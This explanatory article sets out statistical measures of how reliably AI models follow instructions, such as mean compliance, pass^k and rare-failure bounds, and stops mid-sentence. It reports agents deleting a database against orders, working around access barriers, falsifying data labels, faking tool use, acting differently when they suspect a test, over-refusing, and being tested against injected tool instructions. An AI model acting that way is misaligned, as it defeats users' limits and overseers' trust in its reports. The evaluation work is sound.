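# Average-case and worst-case measures of how steerable AI models are

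## What a steerability score is made of

Steerability is the degree to which an AI model's behaviour follows legitimate instructions, including instructions that set limits, correct the model or order it to stop. Most of the evidence comes from large language models, which write text one fragment at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities they compute, and from agents, which are language models that can also act through other software. Developers and outside researchers measure steerability by giving a model a set of test prompts and counting how often it complies. They can combine the counts into a single score in several ways, and different methods can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

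These failures are often mundane. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Both developers had judged their agents capable beforehand.

### Which instructions count

The word "legitimate" needs a definition because the people who instruct a model can disagree. OpenAI uses a chain of command, described in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Each instruction and policy has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. If a user asks for help with a bomb, for example, the model should follow a safety rule that neither users nor developers can override. In the October edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025)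 states the general rule that models should obey users and developers, except on specific categories of request that call for refusal or a safely limited answer.

A refusal can count as compliance. When a test measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, the developer's limit is the legitimate instruction, and the model should not follow the user's request. Results from attacks on models are therefore relevant to steerability. A developer who ranked authority differently would score some of the same outputs differently, and statistics cannot settle that disagreement.

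Researchers also use "steerability" more narrowly. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) use it to mean whether a model reliably satisfies a wide range of user goals. They asked models to rewrite texts to be, for example, longer or more formal, and found that the models also changed features they hadn't been asked to change. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025), people had five attempts to get a model to produce a chosen headline, mostly with poor results. Both uses are close to the definition above but leave out the limits and the orders to stop.

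Two further meanings of "steerability" are more distant. In activation steering, researchers add a vector to the numbers a model computes internally. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) defines "steerability" as the slope of the model's response as that vector gets stronger, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) still uses the word in this sense. The other meaning concerns personas. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024) measures how far prompts can push a model along dimensions such as openness or narcissism. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tests control over personality and language features but leaves out tool use and safety-critical domains. A model could do well on all of these measures and still carry on after an order to stop.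 High persona steerability may even be a bad sign, because one of the dimensions in the 2024 persona work is the belief that the ends justify the means, and a model that any user can talk into that belief probably won't keep to its limits.

### From a single trial to a distribution

The smallest unit of evidence is a trial, meaning one run of a model on one prompt or task. The prompt is everything the model receives, including the instruction under test and any surrounding context, such as a long document or a half-finished job.

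A judge then marks the trial as compliance or failure. The judge can be a few lines of code if a program can check the requirement, such as a maximum word count. IFEval, the benchmark that *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from, contains requirements of this kind. For vaguer requirements, researchers tend to use another language model as the judge, and then they need a cut-off. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that grades harmfulness in five steps from 0 to 1, where scores of 0.75 and above count as harmful.

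A judge's mistakes limit how low a failure rate a test can measure. If a judge wrongly flags one compliant output in a thousand, a perfect model will appear to fail 0.1% of the time, and more trials will not reveal whether the true rate is zero or one in a million. Missed failures are more worrying, and Angell and colleagues concede that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could do harm that the judge misses. The test items can be wrong too. If the answer key is wrong, a model that behaves correctly is marked as failing every time. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, which simulates a customer-service desk, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

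Over many runs of the same prompt, the share of failures approaches the failure probability q, which is the chance that the model fails on that prompt in a single run. The compliance probability is p = 1 − q. Each prompt has its own q, so a set of prompts gives a distribution of q values, and every steerability score summarizes that distribution.

The distribution also needs weights. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, borrows the term for these from traditional software engineering, where the "operational profile" is the mix of demands a system meets in use. If P(x) is the share of use that prompt x accounts for, the overall failure probability is

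q̄ = Σ P(x) · q(x).

The weight given to each test can affect an average score as much as the model does. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. Its average is 73% if the two tests count equally and 84% if the easier one counts four times as much.

There are four main summaries:

- The mean compliance rate is the average of p over all prompts.
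- pass^k is the chance that k independent trials of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks.
- The worst-prompt measure is the failure probability on whichever prompt has the highest q.
- Rare-event estimation gives the probability of a failure too uncommon to count by ordinary sampling.

Capability tests often report pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. That makes sense for a mathematical proof, where one success is enough, but it is of little use for an order to stop. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends reporting pass@k and pass^k together, and criticizes the many evaluations that report only the single-attempt rate, often from one run.

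### Sampling, prompts and adversaries

A model's results vary by chance on the same prompt, differ from one prompt to another, and depend on whether someone chose the prompt to make the model fail.

Chance comes from the way models generate text, and turning down the randomness does not remove it. Rabanser and colleagues set the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero wherever the model allowed it. Outcomes still changed from run to run, and they point to causes such as rounding and server load. Angell and colleagues show how much a single run can miss. They gave five small open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, with no attempt to trick the models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next fragment, it answered harmfully on 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it answered harmfully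 at least once on 74.0%. Qwen2.5-7B started from the same 1.6% and reached 63.9%, so a test with one answer per request would not have shown a difference between the two models.

Differences between prompts can be larger still, even when the prompts mean the same thing. The same researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without adversarial intent. On one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from roughly one in eight million to 28% under the worst rewording. Dong and colleagues found a smaller effect in ordinary instruction-following. Their measure, reliable@k, tests variants of a prompt instead of repeating the same prompt as pass^k does. They wrote nine close variants of each IFEval prompt and required the model to pass the original and all nine variants. GPT-5, the most reliable of their 46 models, fell from 95.9% on the original prompts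 to 78.4% on this test.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these two kinds of variation with a standard identity, the law of total variance. For trials that a judge marks simply as pass or fail, it reads

q̄(1 − q̄) = Var[q] + E[q(1 − q)].

The first term on the right is the variance of q across prompts, which Wang calls data variance. The second is the variance from sampling on a fixed prompt, averaged over prompts, which he calls prediction variance. The left-hand side is the total variance and depends only on the mean failure rate, so knowing that rate doesn't tell us how the variance splits between the two terms. To find the split, we have to run the same prompts repeatedly.

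This identity does not apply to adversaries, because they do not draw prompts at random. They look for prompts with a high q, learn from refusals and try again, so the relevant number moves from the average of q towards its maximum, as far as their limited number of attempts allows. Work on reliability usually leaves this out. Rabanser and colleagues exclude adversarial attacks from their scope, and Zhao treats security as a separate property that needs its own threat analysis. This division seems reasonable, but it means that a good reliability score does not guarantee resistance to attacks.

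### Failures over many uses

A failure probability means little until we know how many chances the failure has to occur. Call that number the exposure, N. Two formulas connect them:

expected number of failures = N · q

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − q)^N

The expected number of failures, N · q, and the probability of at least one failure are nearly equal when N · q is far below 1. If q is one in a million and N is 10,000, both are about 0.01. The gap widens as N · q grows. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day with a failure probability of one in a million, and treat the two quantities as approximately equal, at 1. The expected number of failures is 1 per day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is only 63%, because some days have two or three failures and others have none.

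The formula for the expected number of failures assumes only that q is the average failure probability over the N occasions. The formula for the chance of at least one failure also assumes that the occasions are independent, so that a failure on one doesn't change the chance of a failure on the next. If prompts vary, each occasion must use a fresh draw from the deployment distribution, and q is then the mean, q̄.

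In real use, responses are often not independent, because users repeat themselves and the turns of one conversation share a history. Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent responses can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials. The results of Dong and colleagues also suggest dependence. If GPT-5 passed each of the ten variants independently with probability 95.9%, it would pass all ten about 66% of the time. It actually passed all ten 78.4% of the time, so unless the variants were easier than the originals, its failures cluster on the same test cases.

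### Two models with the same mean

Rabanser and colleagues observe that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. In an extreme case, model A fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while model B always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean compliance rate | 99% | 99% |
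| pass^8 | 92.3% | 99% |
| At least one failure: 100 prompts drawn at random, one run each | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| At least one failure: one prompt drawn at random, 100 runs | 63.4% | 1% |
| At least one failure: worst prompt, 100 runs | 63.4% | 100% |

Model A has a 0.99^8, or 92.3%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row on any given prompt. Model B succeeds in all eight runs on 99% of prompts and fails in all eight on the other 1%, so its pass^8 equals its mean. The total variance in Wang's identity is 0.0099 for both models, but it comes entirely from sampling for A and entirely from differences between prompts for B.

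*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether an agent solves them on every run, some runs or none. This sorting would show the difference between models A and B. Over eight runs, about 7.7% of model A's prompts fall in the middle group, while model B has none there and gets 1% of its prompts wrong on every run.

The fourth row shows the effect of dependence. If each user runs one random prompt 100 times, the average is one failure per user with either model. With A, most users will see at least one failure. With B, 99 users in 100 will see none, and the other will see all 100 runs fail.

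B looks preferable for a business that runs the same routine task all day. Rabanser and colleagues likewise hold that a system that fails in expected ways is better than one that fails rarely but unpredictably. B is also easier to repair than A, whose failures aren't tied to particular prompts that could be blocked. Running B once on each of 300 random prompts has a 95% chance of turning up at least one bad prompt, which a tester can then confirm with a rerun and perhaps block.

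The same regularity is a liability against an attacker. Someone who knows one of B's bad prompts succeeds on every try, but needs 100 tries against A for a 63.4% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who tries 100 prompts at random does no better against B than against A, as the third row shows, so B's weakness to attack depends on how hard its bad prompts are to find.

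## Mean compliance rates

In many published evaluations, models A and B would get the same single figure, a mean compliance rate of 99%. This is the number of compliant runs divided by the total number of runs. If the prompts are a random sample from a larger population, this rate estimates how often the model complies across that population, and one minus the rate estimates how often it fails.

Researchers write many test prompts by hand, though, or pick them because earlier models got them wrong. The mean compliance rate on these prompts still describes the test distribution correctly, but it describes the deployment distribution only if the two are similar, and researchers have to show that they are.

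### Scores on conflicting instructions

Older instruction-following tests such as IFEval, from 2023, check whether a model meets requirements that nothing else in the prompt contradicts. Strong models such as GPT-5 have little room left to improve on them. Newer tests include instructions that conflict with each other. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, call the ranking of system, developer, user and tool instructions the "instruction hierarchy". System instructions appear at the start of a conversation and apply throughout it. Tool instructions arrive inside text that the model fetches, such as a web page or an email. Training on conflicts between these kinds of instructions raised GPT-5-Mini's average over 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. The same researchers warn that models can learn to refuse too much, so a hierarchy score should be reported with a score on prompts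 without any conflict.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, five times each. Mean compliance was 84.6% when a user's request conflicted with the system's instructions and 69.6% when text from a tool conflicted with the user's request. On prompts without a conflict, the averages were 96.6% and 98.3%, respectively. Overall scores for individual models ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

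McCauley and colleagues sort the test prompts into 48 families of requirement and the families into seven categories, such as response format or disclosure of information. To get these percentages, they average within each family, then over the families in a category, then over the categories, and finally over the two kinds of conflict. With equal weights at each of these steps, the average model scores 77.1%. Weighting the two kinds of conflict by their number of prompts (499 with users, 1,824 with tools) would lower that to about 72.8%. Equal weights are a sensible way to compare models, but they aren't based on how often each conflict occurs in actual use.

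Mean compliance also depends on how the rule is worded and how success is defined. It rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system's rule included clauses such as an order to ignore attempts to override it. It fell to 85.0% at the strictest level, but the model also had to give a prescribed refusal at that level, so the fall doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often.

Developers now report near-perfect scores on their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's flagship model, scored 99.99% on instruction-hierarchy tests in which an automated attacker tries to override higher-priority instructions. On malicious instructions in third-party content, the score rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. But OpenAI also tested Astra in simulated office work where it ran into barriers such as an access-denied error. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra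 looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither the 99.99% score nor the 81% of office runs in which Astra respected the barrier is its general rate of compliance.

### Sampling error and rare failures

Suppose a tester runs a model once on each of n independent prompts. The number of failures then follows a binomial distribution, and the observed failure rate has a standard error of

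SE = √( q̄(1 − q̄) / n ).

Testers don't know q̄, so they use the observed rate in its place. If they have observed a fair number of failures, the true rate lies within two standard errors of the observed rate about 95% of the time.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator whose results appear in OpenAI's card, gave Astra a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, with a standard error of 0.04 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs, with a standard error of 4.8 points. When failures are rare, the standard error divided by the failure rate is roughly one over the square root of the number of failures, so Astra's 17 failures give a relative error of about 24%.

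When no run fails, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean certainty. Testers usually use the rule of three instead. If each run fails with probability q, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − q)^n. This equals 5% when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no failures in n runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that q is below about 3/n. Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 further runs in which Apollo's prompts explained what harm inaccurate data would do, so its failure probability under those prompts is probably below 0.015%.

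For a true failure probability of 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000, the numbers look like this:

| Runs | Expected failures | Chance of seeing none | Relative standard error | 95% upper bound if none seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 1,000% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% | 100% | 0.003% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5% | 58% | 0.001% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 32% | 0.0003% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | practically zero | 10% | 0.00003% |

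A test with 1,000 prompts would almost certainly give this model a perfect score. Showing that q is below 10⁻⁵ takes 300,000 runs without a failure, and a model just below that threshold would have about a 95% chance of failing at least once. To have a 95% chance of passing without a failure, the model's true failure probability must be no higher than about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, nearly sixty times lower than the threshold.

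Repeating the same prompts doesn't get around this. If a tester runs m prompts r times each, the variance of the observed mean is

Var[q]/m + E[q(1 − q)]/(m · r),

and extra repetitions shrink only the second term. For model A, which fails 1% of the time on every prompt, 2,000 runs give a standard error of 0.22 points whether the tester uses 2,000 prompts once or 100 prompts 20 times. For model B, which always fails on 1% of prompts, the second design gives a standard error of 1.0 point, no better than running the 100 prompts once.

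McCauley and colleagues report error margins as the spread over five reruns of the same prompts, which was at most 2.5 points for a model's overall score. This spread reflects chance in the model's answers but not the choice of prompts. If a model tends to pass or fail a whole family of requirements together, the test contains closer to 48 independent observations than 2,323. The automated judge is another source of uncertainty. It agreed with human labels on all 300 responses checked, but by the rule of three, that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to 1%.

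Zhao recommends using the upper confidence bound to decide whether to accept a model. In an invented example, the estimated rate of serious failures is 1.8% per conversation, which is below the limit of 2.5%. The upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't support acceptance.

### Simulating a deployment

The most direct way to make a mean represent real use is to take the prompts from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in 2026 with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, as reported in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The conversations came from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026.

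The researchers took a random sample of conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the candidate model write the next reply. An automated grader checked the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content and false claims about tool use. The researchers used the share of replies flagged in each category to forecast how often that misbehaviour would occur after release. They then ran the same graders on real conversations with the released model. They excluded business customers, API use and conversations with attached files, so the results cover only part of OpenAI's traffic.

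The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The main forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the outcomes, but not entirely before the release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 replies, so any forecast that puts the common categories above the rare ones will correlate well. For the 20 published GPT-5.4 rates alone, the correlation is about 0.88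 using the simulation and 0.87 using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

A formal test gave much the same result. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this previous-rate baseline, but overall it didn't. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the old rates were hard to beat. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was closer in 8 of these. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the baseline, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in such categories, and nobody can identify them before release.

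The simulation's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer who relied on the forecast would have expected the problem to shrink, but it tripled.

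Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. To check this, they ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on prompts from its own deployment, so that a change in prompts could not explain any gap between the simulated and real rates. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. For a typical category, the rates they were trying to forecast varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next, although updates to the system's instructions may explain part of this.

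The researchers also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour and calculated how rare a behaviour could be before they would miss it. They assumed that their audit would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times in roughly 700,000 sampled replies. They allowed a total error probability of 5% across up to ten new types, or 0.5% for each. A behaviour has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times when its expected count is about 20, which is a rate of 0.00286% (20 in 700,000). They found no new type in GPT-5.4's real conversations. In retrospect, the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared.

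A behaviour just below this threshold could still occur about 28 times per million replies. OpenAI says the method can measure known behaviours only down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages, and presents it as a complement to adversarial testing and the study of tail risks.

Another advantage of real prompts is that models rarely take them for tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from each traditional evaluation as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, a traditional evaluation will overstate its mean compliance rate.

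Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method with public data. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with 100,000 public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that change. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, using the original conversation and code. A judge choosing between a real and a simulated run then picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%.

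OpenAI later applied this approach to Astra, using 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. If the flags are independent, the difference of 39 has a standard error of about 10, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

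### Why hard prompts are poor forecasters

OpenAI's existing safety tests use Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI says that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. Williams and colleagues tested how well the simulation and the Challenging Prompts predict whether a new model is getting better or worse, using 13 cases in which the actual rate of a type of disallowed content had changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 cases (92%), while the Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%), which is about what guessing would achieve.

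With only thirteen cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 64% to almost 100% for the simulation and from 25% to 81% for the hard prompts. They also assume that the cases are independent, although the cases come from only seven categories. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremist content. The hard prompts produced no failures from any model there, which counts as a tie and therefore as a miss. Without those three cases, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the hard prompts score 7 out of 10.

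There is nevertheless good reason to expect hard prompts to be a worse guide to changes in the mean failure rate in real use. When a new model replaces an old one, the change in the mean failure rate is the sum of w(x) · Δq(x), where Δq(x) is the change in failure probability on prompt x and w(x) is the weight the test gives that prompt. A new model usually improves on some prompts and gets worse on others, so two sets of weights can give changes in opposite directions. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, assistance with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 cases per 100,000 replies in real use, while the failure rate on the corresponding hard prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. The hard prompts give a lot of weight to cases where older models failed and little or none to cases where only the new model fails.

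Zhao makes a related distinction between testing to find faults and testing to estimate how often a system will fail. In a classic study of nine IBM software products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Hard prompts are useful for finding things to fix, but the number of fixes is a poor guide to the failure rate that users will see.

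### Which prompts, which users, how much harm

Even an accurate mean over the right distribution doesn't show where failures occur. In the tests by McCauley and colleagues, GLM 5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, followed the user's instructions in 71.9% of conflicts with tool text. That rate was 91.8% when the tool text was meant to trigger an unauthorized action, but 38.0% when it was meant to change the format of the answer. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar split when it gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Pooling these runs gives a failure rate of 6.2%, although the separate rates were 12.0% and 0.4%. Failures can also be concentrated in a few inputs that a test never samples.

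Zhao argues that reliability is therefore a property of a model and its users together. Different groups send different mixes of prompts, so their failure rates can differ even with the same model. Based on GLM 5's figures, a group would see failures in about 57% of its conflicts if 90% were about format and 10% about unauthorized actions, and in about 14% if those proportions were reversed. Groups can also word the same request differently. Zhao cites an older experiment in which changing the format of prompts without changing their meaning altered LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Users may also disagree about what counts as a failure, since one may accept a tone that another finds unacceptable. The paper's worked example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how large these differences are between real groups.

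A mean compliance rate also hides severity if it counts every failure equally. In the simulation with coding tasks, OpenAI graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Astra received level 1 or 2 flags, such as those for overstated confidence, on 13.62% of tasks, and flags at level 3 or above on 0.063%. Minor flags would make up more than 99% of a combined rate, so serious misbehaviour could become ten times as common and raise that rate by less than 0.6 percentage points. Reporting a separate rate for each level fixes this, but the estimate that matters most then rests on far fewer failures. There were no level 4 flags in the 54,218 tasks, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of roughly one in 18,000 on their rate.

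### When a mean is enough

The mean is still a reasonable measure for small, frequent failures that occur independently and that people can repair. Suppose an assistant ignores a formatting instruction in one reply out of 1,000, and each failure takes someone a minute to correct. Over a million replies, the developer can expect about 1,000 failures and 17 hours of lost time. The standard deviation is about 32 failures, so the actual total will almost always be within 10% of the forecast. Halving the failure rate halves the expected lost time, regardless of which replies are affected.

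If the failures were dependent, the actual total could be far from the expected one. Whether failures can be repaired matters even more than whether they are dependent. If a failure means deleting the only copy of a database, the developer cares more about the chance of even one failure than about the expected total.

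## Repeated trials and the pass^k measure

When a task has to go right every time, a tester can run it repeatedly and check how often all the runs succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to measure this. The benchmark, from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, tests agents on requests to a simulated online shop and a simulated airline.

### How τ-bench works

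A language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent cannot see. The agent talks to the customer and uses software tools to read and change a database of orders or reservations. It also has a written policy on what the company allows. When the conversation ends, a program counts the trial as a success only if the database matches the only correct final state and the agent told the customer everything the task required. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

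In one airline task, the customer wants to change a flight booked on a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids changes to these tickets but allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The agent must refuse the change, but it can offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one. The software blocks only some forbidden actions. For example, the policy sets a free baggage allowance for each type of customer, but the agent must enter the number of paid bags in the booking tool itself.

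τ-bench is partly a test of steerability, because the company's policy has more authority than the customer's request and the agent is able to break it. But it also measures competence, and the balance differs between the retail and airline domains. In the conference version of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), removing the policy lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 61.2% to 56.8% in retail and from 33.2% to 10.8% in airline. The retail rules are close to common sense, so an agent can follow most of them without having read them, while the airline rules are more arbitrary.

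The researchers also read 36 failed retail runs by GPT-4o. In 9 of them, the agent had misunderstood or ignored a rule. In 20 it had got a detail wrong, such as which lamp the customer wanted, and in 7 it had dealt with only part of the request. Most of these failures are weak evidence about whether the agent obeys limits. An agent can also break the policy and still pass the trial. For example, if it returns an item without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, the database still ends up in the correct state.

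### Estimating pass^k

If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, it succeeds in all k independent trials with probability p^k, and pass^k is the average of p^k over all tasks. Testers don't know p, only that the agent succeeded c times in n trials.

The obvious estimate, (c/n)^k, is too high on average. Suppose p is one half and the tester runs two trials to estimate p², which is 25%. The agent succeeds twice with probability 1/4, once with probability 1/2 and never with probability 1/4. The estimate is 1, 1/4 or 0 respectively, so it averages 37.5%.

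Yao and colleagues use an estimator without this bias:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

There are C(n, k) ways to choose a group of k trials out of n, and C(c, k) of these groups contain only successes. Any k trials chosen in advance all succeed with probability p^k, so the expected value of C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of all-success groups, is also p^k. The groups overlap, so they aren't independent, but the expected value of an average doesn't depend on independence.

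If an agent succeeds in six of eight trials, the pass^2 estimate is 15/28, or 53.6%, while squaring 6/8 gives 56.3%. The pass^8 estimate is zero because the only group of eight trials includes the two failures. Running more than k trials per task makes the estimate less crude.

The corresponding formula for pass@k, the chance of at least one success, is

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

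With the same six successes in eight trials, pass@k is 96.4% for k = 2 and 100% for k = 3, since any three of the trials must include a success. Both measures equal the ordinary success rate when k = 1, but pass@k rises and pass^k falls as k grows.

### Unequal tasks

It is tempting to skip the estimator, pool the trials from all tasks into one success rate μ, and report μ^k. This gives pass^k only if the agent is equally likely to succeed on every task. Otherwise pass^k is higher:

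E[p^k] ≥ μ^k, where μ = E[p] and E is the average over tasks.

To prove this, note that the curve x^k bends upwards when k is at least 2. It therefore never falls below the straight line that touches it at x = μ, which means that for every task

p^k ≥ μ^k + k · μ^(k−1) · (p − μ).

Averaging both sides over the tasks removes the last term, because p − μ averages to zero, and preserves the inequality. So when k is large, tasks with above-average p raise the average of p^k by more than tasks equally far below average lower it. For example, if two tasks have success probabilities of 90% and 50%, their mean is 70%. The average of their squares is 53%, compared with 49% for the square of the mean.

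For k = 2, the gap between pass^k and μ^k equals the variance of p across tasks. For larger k, spreading the tasks' success rates further apart while keeping their mean μ fixed also widens the gap. The gap is widest when the agent always succeeds on some tasks and never on the rest, in which case pass^k equals μ for every k. So pass^k lies between μ^k and μ.

On retail tasks in 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in 61.2% of single trials, but its pass^8 was a little under 25%. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been 0.612^8, or about 2%, so its success probability must have varied a lot between tasks. An agent that always succeeded on a quarter of the tasks and succeeded 48% of the time on the others would produce roughly the same two figures, although other mixtures of success rates would too.

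The figure of about 2% is the chance that a shop with GPT-4o as its agent would correctly serve eight customers in a row, each with a randomly chosen task. Each customer independently gets a correct result with probability μ, so the chance that all eight do is μ^8. The chance that the agent would handle the same randomly chosen request correctly eight times in a row is higher, at almost 25%.

Pass^1 and pass^2 can also be used to calculate the two parts of the variance in Wang's identity. The variance between tasks is pass^2 − (pass^1)², and the average variance from chance on a fixed task is pass^1 − pass^2. On airline tasks, the leaderboard in the *τ-bench* code repository gives GPT-4o a pass^1 of 42.0% and a pass^2 of 27.3%. The two variances are therefore 0.097 and 0.147, so about 40% of the total comes from differences between tasks and 60% from chance. Some of the chance variation comes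 from the simulated customer. In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues set the agent's sampling temperature to zero and the customer's to one, so the customer's wording varied from trial to trial.

### Results from the successors

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, so the agent might have to talk the customer through turning off airplane mode on a simulated phone. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 74% of single trials in retail, 56% in the airline domain and 34% in telecom. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about equally well in telecom (49%) and the airline domain, but its pass^k fell faster in telecom, which means its airline failures were more concentrated on particular tasks.

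Newer models have almost solved the telecom tasks. Inspect Evals, a collection of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, reports 93.9% for GPT-5 on single trials, with a standard error of 2.3 points. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a third-party score tracker, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. If Claude's score is right, its pass^4 must be between 97.2% and 99.3%, so repeating the trials adds little information. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* page marks the benchmark as saturated.

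Sierra released a harder version in March 2026. According to the *τ³-Bench* announcement, it adds spoken conversations and a banking domain, and corrects many of the older tasks. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the banking domain, where the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents before applying them. Some of the agent's tools appear only in those documents. GPT-5.2 had the best single-trial score, 25.5%, when it could search the documents through a command line. It also had the best pass^4, 13.4% (13 of the 97 tasks), with a different search method.

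| Test | Agent | One trial | All k trials | If tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, 2024 | GPT-4o | 61.2% | under 25% (k = 8) | 2.0% |
| Airline, 2024 | GPT-4o | 42.0% | 20.0% (k = 4) | 3.1% |
| Banking, 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 24.7% | 13.4% (k = 4) | 0.4% |
| Banking with the right documents supplied, 2026 | Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.7% | 26.8% (k = 4) | 2.5% |

By 13 May 2026, the best single-trial score in banking had risen to 37.4%, according to Barres's *news* page.

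These low scores mostly reflect difficulty with searching and reasoning. Shi and colleagues trace about 23% of failures to inefficient searches and unwarranted assumptions, and about 14.5% to products whose terms depend on one another. Only about 4% come from accepting a customer's claim without checking it. In one such task, the customer says the bank has approved a dispute and asks for the money, but the bank's system shows that the dispute is still under review. Many agents pay anyway, which is closer to a failure of steerability because they let the customer's claim override the bank's procedure.

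### Faults in the tests

Some of the failures in the older results came from faults in the test. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked every retail and airline task and found that errors in the answer keys had capped scores at about 92% in retail and 70% in airline. For example, one airline policy allows compensation for a delay only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation. But the answer key required a $150 certificate for a customer who wanted neither, so an agent that followed the policy failed.

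Cuadron and colleagues corrected the keys and added missing details to the customers' instructions. These are averages over three runs, not pass^k scores:

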